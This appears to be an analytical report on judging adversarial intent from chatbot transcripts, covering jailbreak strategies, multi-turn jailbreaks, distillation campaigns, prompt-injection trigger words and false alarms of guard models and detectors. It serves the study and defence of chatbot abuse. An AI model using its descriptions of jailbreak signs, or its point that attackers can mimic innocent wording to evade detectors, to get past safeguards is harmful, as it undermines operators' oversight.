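# How Reliably Can Investigators Infer Adversarial Intent from a Chatbot Transcript?

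## The reviewer's question and how accuracy is measured

Companies that run chatbots screen conversations for abuse. A classifier (software that sorts text into categories) or a person flags a suspicious conversation, and a reviewer reads it and decides what happened and what to do. The job is hardest when the reviewer has only the transcript, which is the text of the conversation without any network, device, timing or account records. The reviewer must then judge from the text whether the user had adversarial intent, meaning an aim to make the chatbot do what its operator forbids or to use it to cause harm. The usual innocent explanation is clumsy use, which is ordinary use that looks suspicious because of poor wording, repetition, odd formatting or a sensitive subject. Research relevant to telling the two apart comes from AI safety, forensic linguistics and the statistics of medical testing.

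In an invented case, a user asks a pharmacy's chatbot for the details of another customer's order. The chatbot refuses. The user rewords the request slightly four times, gets a refusal each time, and then says they are a member of staff.

This transcript could come from an impostor who wants somebody's medical details, a script that tries different wordings to see which gets through, or a carer who has come to collect a parent's prescription, can't see why the chatbot won't help, and eventually tells a small lie to get past it. The script is an example of automated probing, the general term for using a program to send messages to a chatbot and find out how it responds, whether an attacker, a researcher or the operator runs the program.

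### Four questions inside one

A single verdict doesn't fit the carer, who wanted something harmless but also tried to get round the chatbot's limits. "Was this user adversarial?" combines at least four questions: what the user wanted, whether they tried a bypass, whether a machine wrote or sent the messages, and who was behind them. The writer and sender of a message may also differ, since a person can paste in text that a language model wrote, and a program can send text that a person wrote.

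A jailbreak attempt is a message written to get a chatbot to give what its rules tell it to withhold, whatever the motive, and harmless attempts are common. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. The researchers avoided the word "jailbreak" and asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, and then whether the person had tried to get the refused output anyway. About a quarter had, 114 of them once and 117 several times. They cited entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and wanting a particular piece of information about equally often. One respondent had been writing a book with a gory scene in it. Another insisted that the chatbot had misread the request and that they had done nothing wrong. These are self-reports from the summer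 of 2024, and people may well leave out their worse motives, but a great many respondents would have to be lying for most of that quarter to be attackers.

A user can have a harmful aim without using a trick. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people label difficult chatbot prompts for harm. One prompt in the most harmful category simply asked for an insult for someone with a hairy back. Another, labeled "completely safe", resembled a jailbreak, with a dystopian future and a sharpshooter named Raven, but asked for tips on aiming in a video game. The collection the prompts came from has separate labels for "adversarial" and "harmful", and these two examples show why a reviewer needs both.

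The pharmacy's own engineers might also run those same six messages from a script every night to check that the chatbot still refuses them. The messages would be an automated attempt at a bypass, but nobody would be trying to get anyone's prescription. The transcript could still match the impostor's word for word.

### What the transcript leaves out

A transcript contains the user's words, their order, the spelling and formatting, the chatbot's replies, and anything the user says about themselves. It does not contain the gaps between messages, the network address, the device, the age of the account, the user's other conversations, or anything that happened outside the chat. Most of these would help with the pharmacy case. Six messages within two seconds would suggest an automated script, and an account that had asked about forty other customers that morning would be unlikely to belong to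 a carer.

Operators rely heavily on this missing material in their own investigations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns in which rival AI laboratories used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its chatbot Claude and train their own models on the answers. One example prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with transparent reasoning. Anthropic concedes that this prompt may look benign on its own. The pattern appeared only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic identified those responsible from network addresses, the technical data attached to each request and, in one campaign, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A reviewer with only one of those conversations would have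 had neither the pattern nor the evidence of who was behind it.

OpenAI has met the same problem in computer security. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone planning to repair a program or to break into it. OpenAI responded by no longer relying on the request alone and asking who was making it. Its current scheme, described in *Request Daybreak Access*, requires identification and an account of the user's professional purpose. OpenAI does not expect even these checks to prevent all misuse.

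### Measuring a judgement against the truth

To find out how often readers get an intention right, somebody has to know the intention. Sarcasm is a useful stand-in here, because the writer knows whether they meant it and the reader has to infer it. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, and had them explain each sarcastic one and rewrite it without the sarcasm. Three outsiders then read the tweets, and the majority label counted as the readers' verdict. For 459 tweets the results were these:

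| | Readers judged it sarcastic | Readers judged it not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

Most of the standard measures can be calculated directly from such a table. Medicine uses the same measures for diagnostic tests, as in the glossary of *Molecular Biomarkers in Cancer*.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test or reviewer catches, here 61 of 87, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases wrongly marked, here 50 of 372, or 13%. (Medical papers usually report specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate.) Positive predictive value is the share of marked cases that are true cases, here 61 of 111, or 55%. Nearly half of the readers' "sarcastic" verdicts were wrong, even though they misjudged only about one innocent tweet in seven, because there were many more innocent tweets than sarcastic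 ones. Positive predictive value therefore falls as the base rate, the share of true cases in the stream, falls.

Many classifiers give each conversation a score instead of a yes or no, and someone has to choose the threshold above which conversations are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots these two rates against each other as the threshold changes, and the area under it (AUROC) summarizes all thresholds in one number. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains that the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC is useful for comparing classifiers but less useful to a reviewer, who has to work at one threshold, because two classifiers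 with the same AUROC can produce very different numbers of false alarms at that threshold.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio shows how much one particular piece of text should change a reviewer's estimate, which none of these measures does. It is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. According to *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, the ratio for a "yes" in a yes-or-no verdict is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. For the sarcasm readers, that is 0.70 divided by 0.134, or about 5.2.

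Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, takes its simplest form with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Before anyone read a tweet, the odds that it was sarcastic were 87 to 372, or 0.23. Multiplying those odds by 5.2 gives 1.22, or 61 to 50, which are the counts in the "judged it sarcastic" column.

Forensic linguists, who compare texts for the courts, report only the likelihood ratio from this formula, not the final odds. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* (2024) gives two reasons: the expert cannot know what the court already believed, and the final odds concern guilt, which is for the court to decide. Chat review has no judge, but this separation is still useful because the words in the transcript supply only the ratio. The reviewer has to find out from another source how often impostors, scripts and carers use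 this pharmacy's chatbot.

### When the ratio is 1

Suppose one in a thousand requests from people repairing software is "find vulnerabilities in my code", and so is one in a thousand requests from intruders. The likelihood ratio is 0.001 divided by 0.001, or 1. Multiplying the odds that the sender is an intruder by 1 leaves them unchanged, so the request is no evidence either way.

A more experienced reader can't rescue the situation. Whatever a reviewer does with a transcript, the verdict depends on the text, plus perhaps some mood or chance that has nothing to do with the user. The probability that an attacker gets the verdict "attack" is then a sum over all possible texts:

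P(verdict | attacker) = Σ P(verdict | text) × P(text | attacker)

The sum for an innocent user is the same except that P(text | innocent) replaces the last term. If both kinds of user are equally likely to produce each text, the two sums are equal, so sensitivity equals the false positive rate and AUROC is 0.5 for every reviewer and every classifier. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious or more lenient raises or lowers both rates together, without getting any better at telling the two kinds of user apart.

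Whole transcripts rarely have a ratio of exactly 1. A long conversation gives the user many chances to write something that one kind of person writes more often than another, and a reader's skill is largely knowing what those things are. But skill can't raise the ratio above what the text supports, and an attacker can lower it by copying how innocent users write.

This matters for reading the research because test sets often write the intent into the prompt. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) is a set of prompts that present the same task in benign, malicious and dual-use versions (dual-use means it could serve either purpose), with the same subject, type of task and level of detail. It carefully tests whether a chatbot adapts its help to the purpose expressed in the prompt, but a real impostor can choose which version to send and has every reason to choose the benign one. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025)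 pairs the same query, such as how to make fire without matches, with a harmless scenario and a malicious one. Without the scenarios, the two texts are identical, so the ratio is 1. The study's instructions for human raters include the label "ambiguous" for requests that could reasonably be either, which is probably the right label for the query alone.

### Agreement is a different thing from accuracy

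Oprea and Magdy could fill in their table because the writers told them the truth. Most users whose conversations get flagged aren't asked what they intended, and an attacker would have reason to lie. So most studies of intent in chatbot messages give the same messages to several readers and report how often the readers agree.

Raw agreement flatters the readers. In the artificial data of the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, an observer who answers "no" to everything still matches a colleague 80% of the time, because the colleague says "no" to 80 cases in 100. Kappa corrects for this:

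κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their overall rate of saying "yes" but assigned their answers at random. Kappa is 1 when they agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. UCSF's *Reliability and measurement error*, a textbook chapter on medical tests, gives the example of two radiologists who classify 200 X-rays as normal or abnormal. They agree on 150, or 75%. One calls 70 abnormal and the other 60, so the expected agreement is 56% and kappa is (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.43. If each instead calls five X-rays abnormal, with none in common, they agree on 95% but kappa is about zero.

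Agreement about chatbot logs also looks much weaker once it is corrected for chance. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of real conversations, two people judged whether the chatbot had completed the user's task. They agreed on 62% of the sample, but kappa was only 0.25. Intent to harm seems much harder to judge than task completion.

If reviewers' skill stays constant, kappa is highest when half the cases are of the kind they are looking for, and it falls as those cases become rarer. Kappa measured on a balanced test set will therefore usually be higher than the same reviewers would reach on live traffic, where attacks may be a small minority.

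The larger problem is that reviewers can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Two reviewers with the same training, who both believe that repeating a refused request is the mark of an attacker, will agree about the carer and both be wrong. According to the UCSF chapter, agreement does not guarantee accuracy, but a test on which readers disagree cannot be very accurate.

Ferrao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.55 for whether a prompt was harmful. Their six raters were students who saw only the prompt and were told not to assume anything about the user's true motivation beyond what the text supported. That rule is sensible for labelling text, but it means the kappa measures how similarly people read a prompt, not how well they can tell what the user wanted. The raters' labels also differed from the original ones on 27.5% of prompts, and no record of the users' aims exists to show which set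 was right. OpenAI's researchers had a similar problem in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), where a model classified prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious from the prompt alone. They call intent "relatively subjective" and note that their classifier leaned towards "malicious" on some prompts that were arguably dual-use.

When researchers can check readers' judgments against the author's own account, agreement among readers is a poor guide to accuracy, whether it is high or low. Pairs of readers in the sarcasm study had kappas of only 0.36 to 0.39, but their majority verdict had a kappa of 0.51 with the authors' own labels, calculated from the table above. Voting cancels some of the readers' separate mistakes, though not the ones they share. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people who labelled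 the emotions in their own posts, then had strangers and language models guess those emotions. The models generally agreed with one another more than the human readers did. They also caught more of the emotions that authors reported, 50% on average against 29% for readers of the author's own age group, gender and race. But when a model named an emotion, it was right 38% of the time, the same as those readers.

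Neither group of writers had much reason to hide anything, so both results probably overstate how well anyone could infer an attacker's intent. Researchers can avoid the problem of dishonesty by assigning purposes in advance, as in *Let Them Down Easy!*, but then participants don't really hold the purposes they are given. The remaining option is to check outside records. The pharmacy could check whether the user is on its staff list, which would establish whether the last message was true but not what they wanted with the order.

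## Judging what the user wanted

What the user wanted is usually the question a reviewer most needs to answer, and it is the hardest of the four to check. Ferrao and colleagues built a dataset called AIMS that shows how consistently people judge a user's aim from a single prompt.

### Six readers and 1,275 difficult prompts

The prompts came from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labeled safe or harmful. The researchers trained three classifiers on a tenth of it and ran them on the rest. They kept the prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65, too close to even to classify confidently. WildGuardMix labels 70% of these as adversarial, which roughly means that they read like jailbreak attempts.

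The six student raters labelled the prompts in October 2025, after all practising on the same 30. Each wrote one sentence about what the user was trying to get, and rated the harm on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". The median time was 57 seconds. Students could reject prompts that were nonsensical or too ambiguous. The researchers dropped 11% of the annotations, mostly because of these rejections, which left 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts. Reviewers of flagged conversations can't always discard the ambiguous ones, so these exclusions probably make the agreement figures a little higher than reviewers would achieve.

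The kappa of 0.55 comes from the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, after the researchers merged the four points into "safe" and "harmful". Suppose each student calls half the prompts harmful. Two students would then agree on half of them by chance, and rearranging the formula for kappa gives:

observed agreement = 0.5 + 0.55 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.775

They would disagree about 22.5% of prompts. If every prompt really is either safe or harmful, one student must be wrong in each disagreement. When two students each label 100 prompts, at least 22.5 of their 200 labels would therefore be wrong, or about 11%. The error rate could be higher, and kappa can't show by how much, because both students can be wrong when they agree.

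In about 40% of comparisons, both students chose the same end of the scale. When they differed, it was usually by one step, but a single step in the middle, from "uncertain safe" to "uncertain harmful", reverses the verdict.

The students reversed WildGuardMix's labels on 27.5% of prompts, changing 15.2% of all prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were much more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among the others (7.0%). (The paper describes these two figures as shares of the prompts that WildGuardMix labelled safe, but they average out to 15.2% only if they are shares of all the prompts in each group.) Ferrao and colleagues suggest that adversarial wording hides harmful intent from automated labellers better than from people. The students may also have become suspicious of anything that looked like a trick, although their instructions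 were to describe the goal and leave out the attack pattern. The labels alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Agreeing on the aim but not on the harm

Some of the disagreement may come from readers who agree on what the user wanted but still rate the prompt differently. One prompt asked for a comedy sketch that would seem to deal with refugees but use misdirection. The annotator wrote that the user wanted a script for a comedy sketch about refugees, and rated the prompt "uncertain harmful". Another reader could accept that description and still call the prompt safe, because they expect a different sketch or have a different view of what is acceptable in comedy. A second prompt asked how to become apprentice to a master poison-maker in a role-playing game, and its label was "uncertain safe".

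The written intents had an average similarity of 0.62 on a software measure of closeness in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, but this is hard to interpret because the paper gives no chance level for comparison. A check on 100 pairs of descriptions, each with one sentence from a student and one from a language model, is more useful. Two people judged whether the model's version misrepresented the user's goal. They agreed on 80% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.60, so even when the intent was already written in plain words, people didn't fully agree on whether two accounts of it matched.

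The labels do contain some useful information. When the researchers trained the same classifier on the students' labels instead of WildGuardMix's, its average F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and positive predictive value) rose from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding the written intents raised it to 0.822. The gains are small, and the tests used to measure them also depend on someone's interpretation of each prompt.

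A review team's agreement could differ from the students' kappa of 0.55. The prompts were deliberately hard, so raw agreement should be higher on ordinary traffic. But if an operator closes clear cases automatically and sends uncertain ones to people, its reviewers will also see mostly hard cases. Trained reviewers who know the service might do better than students, and a whole conversation gives them more evidence than a single prompt. The larger problem is that there is no record of what the prompts' writers wanted. If a writer lied convincingly, a student who followed the instruction to keep to the text would have described the pretended aim instead of the real one.

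### Stated and unstated purposes

*OpenSafeIntent* reports much higher figures. Four computer science undergraduates checked its 115 sets of matched prompts and confirmed the intended reading 100% of the time for the benign and malicious versions and 97.8% of the time for the dual-use versions.

The *OpenSafeIntent* raters had an easier job, though. They knew which version was supposed to be which and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the benign prompt was actually benign. Two of the four were also co-authors. A language model wrote the prompts, and a second model classified the intent of each one. Prompts that didn't come across as intended went back for rewriting, and the researchers discarded any set that still failed, so most of the unclear prompts were gone before the students saw any. AIMS kept the prompts that were hard to classify, which probably explains much of the gap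 between the two papers.

Ambiguous prompts still led to more disagreement among raters in the cleaned-up set. The same raters scored a chatbot's answers to 120 of the prompts for harm, on a scale from 0 to 3. A single rater's score differed from the average of the other three by about 0.25 points for benign and malicious prompts, but by 0.56 points for dual-use ones.

In other kinds of conversation, too, people agree more about what a writer says openly than about what the writer implies. In *EMBRACE* (2025), annotators who could see the full conversation labelled the user's stance and any opinion the user implied. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.83 for stance and 0.57 for implied opinion in one part of the data, and 0.55 and 0.40 in another.

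Readers can identify a stated purpose fairly reliably, even when it is false, as when an impostor writes "I'm collecting this for my mother". A carer who really is collecting an order for her mother may just type the order number and ask what's in it, because people don't usually explain themselves to a chatbot. A reviewer who treats a stated good purpose as reassuring and its absence as suspicious will therefore clear the impostor and suspect the carer.

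### Agreement about ordinary tasks

It helps to know how well people agree about a user's purpose when the user has no reason to hide it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations between programmers and coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software on request. Two of its authors read 90 prompts without context and sorted them into seven categories by main purpose, such as writing new code, fixing an error or explaining existing code. They agreed on 68 of the 90, with a kappa of 0.709.

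That looks clearly better than 0.55, but the raw agreement is 75.6%, slightly below the 77.5% calculated above for AIMS. The kappas differ because the studies used different numbers of categories. Two people choosing between "safe" and "harmful" will often agree by chance, whereas the SWE-chat figures imply chance agreement on only about 16% of prompts. The two kappas therefore don't show whether harmful intent is slightly or much harder to read than ordinary intent. The raters also worked under different conditions. Baumann and Padmakumar's team refined their definitions on ten examples until both raters agreed on every label before measuring agreement. They also knew the subject well, and a programmer who wants a bug fixed has little reason to disguise the request.

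Disagreement about whether a user got what they wanted can come more from unclear definitions than from the difficulty of inferring intent. The kappa of 0.25 for task completion mentioned earlier comes from Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), who both read whole conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and labelled the user's task as completed, partly completed or not completed. Of their 97 disagreements, 51 were conversations that one called completed and the other called not completed. Most of these contained no real task. For example, a user says "Hi", the chatbot asks what it can do, and the conversation ends. Both readers probably understood this exchange in the same way, but they had no shared rule for labelling it.

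Chat reviewers can run into the same problem. If one of them counts any attempt to get round a refusal as adversarial and another counts only harmful aims, they'll disagree about the carer even when they believe the same things about her. A better rulebook would raise a kappa that is low for this reason, but not one that is low because reviewers don't know whether she really is a carer.

### Detecting lies in writing

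A cover story is a false statement about who the user is or why they are asking. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents to estimate how well people detect false statements. The 24,483 judges, who had no special training or aids, were right 54% of the time on average. They caught 47% of the lies and accepted 61% of the true statements. Judges who read transcripts did about as well as those who listened or watched.

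Professionals don't seem to do much better. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarizes the research as showing that expertise, such as a police officer's, does not help significantly. It adds that researchers often consider even 70% accuracy too low for sensitive uses.

*How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2020) reports the experiment closest to a cover story in a prompt. The researchers asked people online to describe their most significant activity outside work in the coming week. Some described their own plans, while others were given a stranger's plan, such as attending a brother's wedding, and had to pretend it was theirs. The typed statements had a median length of 46 words and concerned the writer's intentions, so they resemble an explanation somebody might type to a chatbot. The researchers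 then paid other people to tell the true statements from the false ones, with a bonus for each correct answer. These readers were right 50% of the time.

The researchers also trained software on word counts from 1,313 of the statements and tested it on the rest, where it was right 69% of the time. Readers who could freely change the software's estimate brought accuracy back down to 51%, mainly by rating false statements as more truthful than the software had. Readers who could change the estimate by at most 10 points out of 100 were right 67% of the time.

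With the likelihood ratio from the previous section, it's possible to work out what a verdict of "lie" would be worth as evidence in each case:

| Who judged | Lies caught | True statements called lies | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge in Bond and DePaulo | 47% | 39% | 1.2 |
| Readers alone in Kleinberg and Verschuere | 24% | 22% | 1.1 |
| Readers free to overrule the software | 25% | 24% | 1.0 |
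| Software alone | 76% | 40% | 1.9 |

If a reviewer starts by thinking a story is as likely to be false as true, a verdict with a ratio of 1.2 should move them from 50% to about 55%. The software's verdict would move them to about 66%.

Even the software's result may not hold for other data. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) had people write arguments for claims they did or did not believe, such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and counted an argument as deceptive if it went against the writer's own belief. The standard verbal signs of lying had almost no relation to deception in any of their three collections, and the classifiers and language models they tested performed near chance. In other researchers' datasets, some signs worked weakly, but which ones worked varied by dataset. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude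 that much of the earlier success came from accidents of data collection.

Fake hotel reviews are a good example of such an accident. Kleinberg and Verschuere mention a study in which software identified them with about 95% accuracy. The genuine reviews came from guests and the fakes from paid writers who had never been to the hotel, so the software may have detected who knew the hotel rather than who was lying.

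Arguing for a claim about watermelon seeds differs from pretending to be a pharmacist, because the writers had little to lose and weren't making anything up about themselves. Kleinberg and Verschuere's task is a closer match, and their software had some success with it. But before using such software, a review team would have to test it on true and false explanations from its own users, and the team will rarely know which are which.

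### Why the usual signs suit chatbots badly

The signs of lying reported in the literature include short texts, vague wording, repetition and a lack of detail. Ordinary chatbot prompts have all of these. Someone who types "need order info, other customer, how" is being brief because they are writing to a machine, and a carer who rewords her question four times is repeating herself because the earlier wordings didn't work.

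People who write in a second language are at particular risk of being wrongly suspected. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which the extra effort of using a second language made truthful accounts simpler and less detailed, so that they resembled deceptive ones. A reviewer who treated simplicity and missing detail as signs of deception would tend to suspect the clumsy users they most need to clear.

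Researchers disagree about whether some signs indicate lying or honesty. In the list that Velutharambath and colleagues compiled from earlier work, liars use fewer first-person pronouns such as "I" and "my", supposedly to distance themselves from the lie. *Developing an ‘Insider Language Index’ as a composite measure*, however, describes evidence that these pronouns are more common in deceitful messages. It also mentions an experiment in which readers of written messages improved from chance to 68% accuracy after learning which kinds of words to look for. If the useful words vary between settings, though, the same training could mislead a reviewer elsewhere.

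Some of the better evidence is missing from the transcript. Researchers at BYU found that people who lie in digital conversations take longer to respond, make more edits and write shorter responses than usual. A plain transcript shows only the length, and a reviewer who doesn't have the user's other conversations can't tell what length is usual for them.

Readers can sometimes judge whether a story makes sense. Kleinberg and Verschuere give the example of a traveller who plans to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which the Underground doesn't serve. The readers in their study had little chance to spot such mistakes, because every statement was about a different stranger's plans. A reviewer at the pharmacy knows more about how its staff work. If they look up orders in an internal system and have no reason to ask the public chatbot, a user's claim to be a member of staff is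 odd, however sincere it sounds. This kind of knowledge seems a better basis for doubting a cover story than its style, though a well-informed impostor can avoid the mistake and a new employee might ask the public chatbot without knowing better.

### From a lie to an aim

Even if the reviewer could detect every lie, the carer would still come under suspicion, because she lied about being staff. The reviewer also has to ask how much more often impostors tell that lie than innocent users do after a refusal.

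With invented figures, say that 90% of impostors make a false claim about themselves at this point and that 30% of innocent users do. For a perfect lie detector, the likelihood ratio for "impostor" is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3. Now replace it with Bond and DePaulo's average judge, who calls 47% of lies and 39% of true statements lies:

P("lie" | impostor) = 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 0.39 = 0.462

P("lie" | innocent) = 0.3 × 0.47 + 0.7 × 0.39 = 0.414

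The ratio falls to 1.1. A human's impression that the user is lying would then be almost no evidence of a harmful aim, even though lying is three times as common among the impostors. Checking the staff list would recover most of the difference, but rereading the message more carefully probably wouldn't.

Reviewers may also make different mistakes from the judges in these experiments. The judges tended to believe people, which psychologists call truth bias. Reviewers see only flagged conversations, so they may well lean towards suspicion. They would then catch more liars but also accuse more honest people. Velutharambath and colleagues saw a similar shift in language models, which called most texts truthful when asked directly but leaned towards "deceptive" when told to reason step by step. The models still performed near chance overall.

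### Do longer conversations reveal more?

Much of this evidence comes from single prompts or short statements, but a reviewer often has twenty messages. There is good reason to think the extra messages help. In a multi-turn jailbreak attack, the user splits a harmful request into steps that each look harmless, so a reviewer can recognize the aim only from the sequence.

The likelihood ratio of a whole conversation is a product:

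ratio for the conversation = ratio for message 1 × ratio for message 2 given message 1 × …

Three messages with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would give a combined ratio of 8, which is substantial, but each ratio has to take the earlier messages into account. The carer's first rewording may be slightly more typical of an impostor than of an innocent user. Once the reviewer knows that this user doesn't accept a refusal, the second and third rewordings are nearly as likely from a stubborn carer as from an impostor, so their ratios are close to 1. A reviewer who counts each one as fresh evidence will become very confident without good reason. The estimate should move a good deal further if the user does something new, such as asking how the pharmacy verifies its staff or giving a second customer's name.

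Evidence on whether readers do better with more text is mixed. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that weighs a benign and an adversarial reading of the whole conversation before the chatbot replies. Two people who judged whole conversations for the project agreed very closely. But programs had generated the attacks from lists of harmful requests, and most of the innocent conversations were ordinary chats on harmless subjects from other datasets, so the subject alone would be enough to classify many of the conversations.

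Agreement can be poor on less clear-cut conversations, even with the full text. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), annotators read conversations between AI agents and marked whether one agent had used means such as deception or coercion on the other. On the 53 transcripts that two people rated, they agreed on 68% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.27.

Agreement in SWE-chat was highest, with a kappa of 0.83, when raters read the preceding conversation and judged whether the user was pushing back against what the agent had just done. Kappa was 0.71 for judging the purpose of a single prompt, and 0.66 for using the whole session to decide what type of user it was, such as someone with vague requests or someone who kept changing their mind. The categories differ, so these numbers can't isolate the effect of context length, but they fit the idea that context helps most when the question is narrow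 and the answer lies in the neighbouring messages.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, tested the effect of context more directly by having a language model label the same exchanges with 4, 8, 12 and 16 turns of context. Switching to a different model changed three to five times as many labels as quadrupling the context did. This suggests that who reads a conversation can matter more than how much of it they see, although the labels described users' states rather than hidden aims, and human readers might make better use of the extra turns.

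Asking the right question can also make a conversation more informative. *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* mentions a study in which people who read transcripts of interviews about the speakers' intentions were right about 70% of the time, well above Kleinberg and Verschuere's readers. However, observers in the paper's own first experiment scored below chance. Interviewers can ask questions that a liar hasn't prepared for. According to *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, a meta-analysis found 71% accuracy for interviews using this technique, against 56% for standard interviews. Critics pointed out that the 71% combined people's judgements with statistical classification of the transcripts. When the two were separated, accuracy was 62% for people and 78% for statistical classification.

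A reviewer reading the transcript can't question the user, but the chatbot could have. It might have asked the supposed staff member which branch they worked at and why they weren't using the internal system. An employee could answer easily, but an unprepared impostor might not be able to. The carer would also be unable to answer, so the chatbot would do better to ask first whether the user was collecting the order for somebody else.

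## Telling a jailbreak attempt from clumsy or curious use

Investigators should find it easier to judge whether a user tried to get round the chatbot's limits than what the user wanted, because the attempt is in the transcript. But the answer still depends partly on what the user was thinking. The same rewording of a refused request may come from someone who believes the chatbot misread it and is only clarifying, or from someone who knows the rules forbid the answer and is attempting a jailbreak to get it anyway.

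### The usual signs and who else produces them

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, sorted jailbreak prompts from public collections by strategy. Their categories include role play, appeals to a special mode with fewer restrictions, and moral arguments for breaking the rules. Strategies like these leave surface signs that a reviewer can spot, but innocent users produce the same signs:

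| Sign | Why an attacker might do it | Who else does it |
|---|---|---|
| Role play or fiction | To make forbidden content part of a story | Novelists, gamers, teenagers with a companion chatbot |
| Claimed authority | To seem entitled to the answer | Real staff, and people who exaggerate to get served |
| Rewording after a refusal | To find a version the chatbot accepts | Anyone who thinks it misunderstood |
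| Odd formatting | To hide a request or make it look official | People pasting from code, spreadsheets or emails |
| Talk of the chatbot's rules | To argue it out of them or find their limits | People asking why it refused, developers, students |

Role play was the most common strategy in the examples Hawkins and colleagues labelled, but it is also an ordinary pastime. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) is a study of young people who use Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. It describes users who insult the characters for fun, play murderers and try to get characters to swear. One complained that the villains "suddenly have morals" and won't murder anybody. That user's transcripts might well contain violence, role play and arguments about the chatbot's limits without the user intending to harm anyone.

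Automated detectors also mistake harmless role-play for jailbreak attempts. *SelfGuard* (2026) reports a test of four jailbreak detectors on 218 harmless role-play prompts. The best detector wrongly flagged 7% of the prompts, and the worst flagged 34%.

Rewording after a refusal looks more suspicious than it should. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 351 people remembered a chatbot refusing them something, and 231 of those, about two-thirds, had tried at least once to get the refused output anyway. The share for any single refusal is probably lower, since people won't push back every time. Even so, a reviewer who treats a second or third attempt as the mark of an attacker will suspect a great many ordinary users. (Whether repetition points to a script is a separate question.)

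There is some evidence that talking about the rules is a sign of a jailbreak attempt. Hawkins and colleagues extracted keywords from jailbreak prompts and from other prompts. "ChatGPT" appeared in both, but references to the company OpenAI and to ethics were more typical of jailbreaks. However, their data consists of single prompts, so it includes few if any users reacting to a refusal, and those are the innocent users most likely to bring up the rules. A customer who types "is this some company policy?" after the pharmacy's chatbot turns them away would match the keyword pattern quite well.

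### False alarms from suspicious words

Researchers have tested automated detectors on harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious. Much of this work concerns prompt injection, text meant to override the instructions an operator gave a chatbot. Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, and some of the same words appear in both.

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) used a test set called NotInject to measure how often detectors mistake harmless sentences for attacks when they contain words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". The researchers found these words by comparing word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts, and three people with security expertise helped narrow the list to 113. A language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the words, and the researchers checked them by hand. Four open-source detectors each wrongly flagged more than 40%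 of the sentences. One flagged a question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code, and gave nearly all its weight to the word "ignore".

Some newer systems do better. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested guard models, language models trained to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Their own guard model gave no false alarms on NotInject, but three established families of guard model gave more false alarms as the number of suspicious words in a prompt rose. They also tested guard models on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% of these, Qwen3Guard's largest version 20%, WildGuard 23% and the smallest version of Granite Guardian 72%. One version of ShieldGemma flagged only 2%, but its poor scores on mixed sets of safe and unsafe text suggest that it rarely flagged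 anything.

The most detailed results come from *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), which collected 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system instructions and similar subjects. Of these, 872 came from public collections of conversations and instructions, and 600 were written to be difficult. The paper's best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on the standard test, where it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts. But it wrongly flagged 31% of the security-related prompts from public collections and 48% of the deliberately difficult ones.

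These figures show how much the worth of a flag depends on who else might have written the message. The F1 score and false positive rate imply that the detector caught nearly 99% of attacks in the standard test. If that figure held elsewhere, the likelihood ratios would be:

against ordinary prompts: 0.987 / 0.0124 ≈ 80

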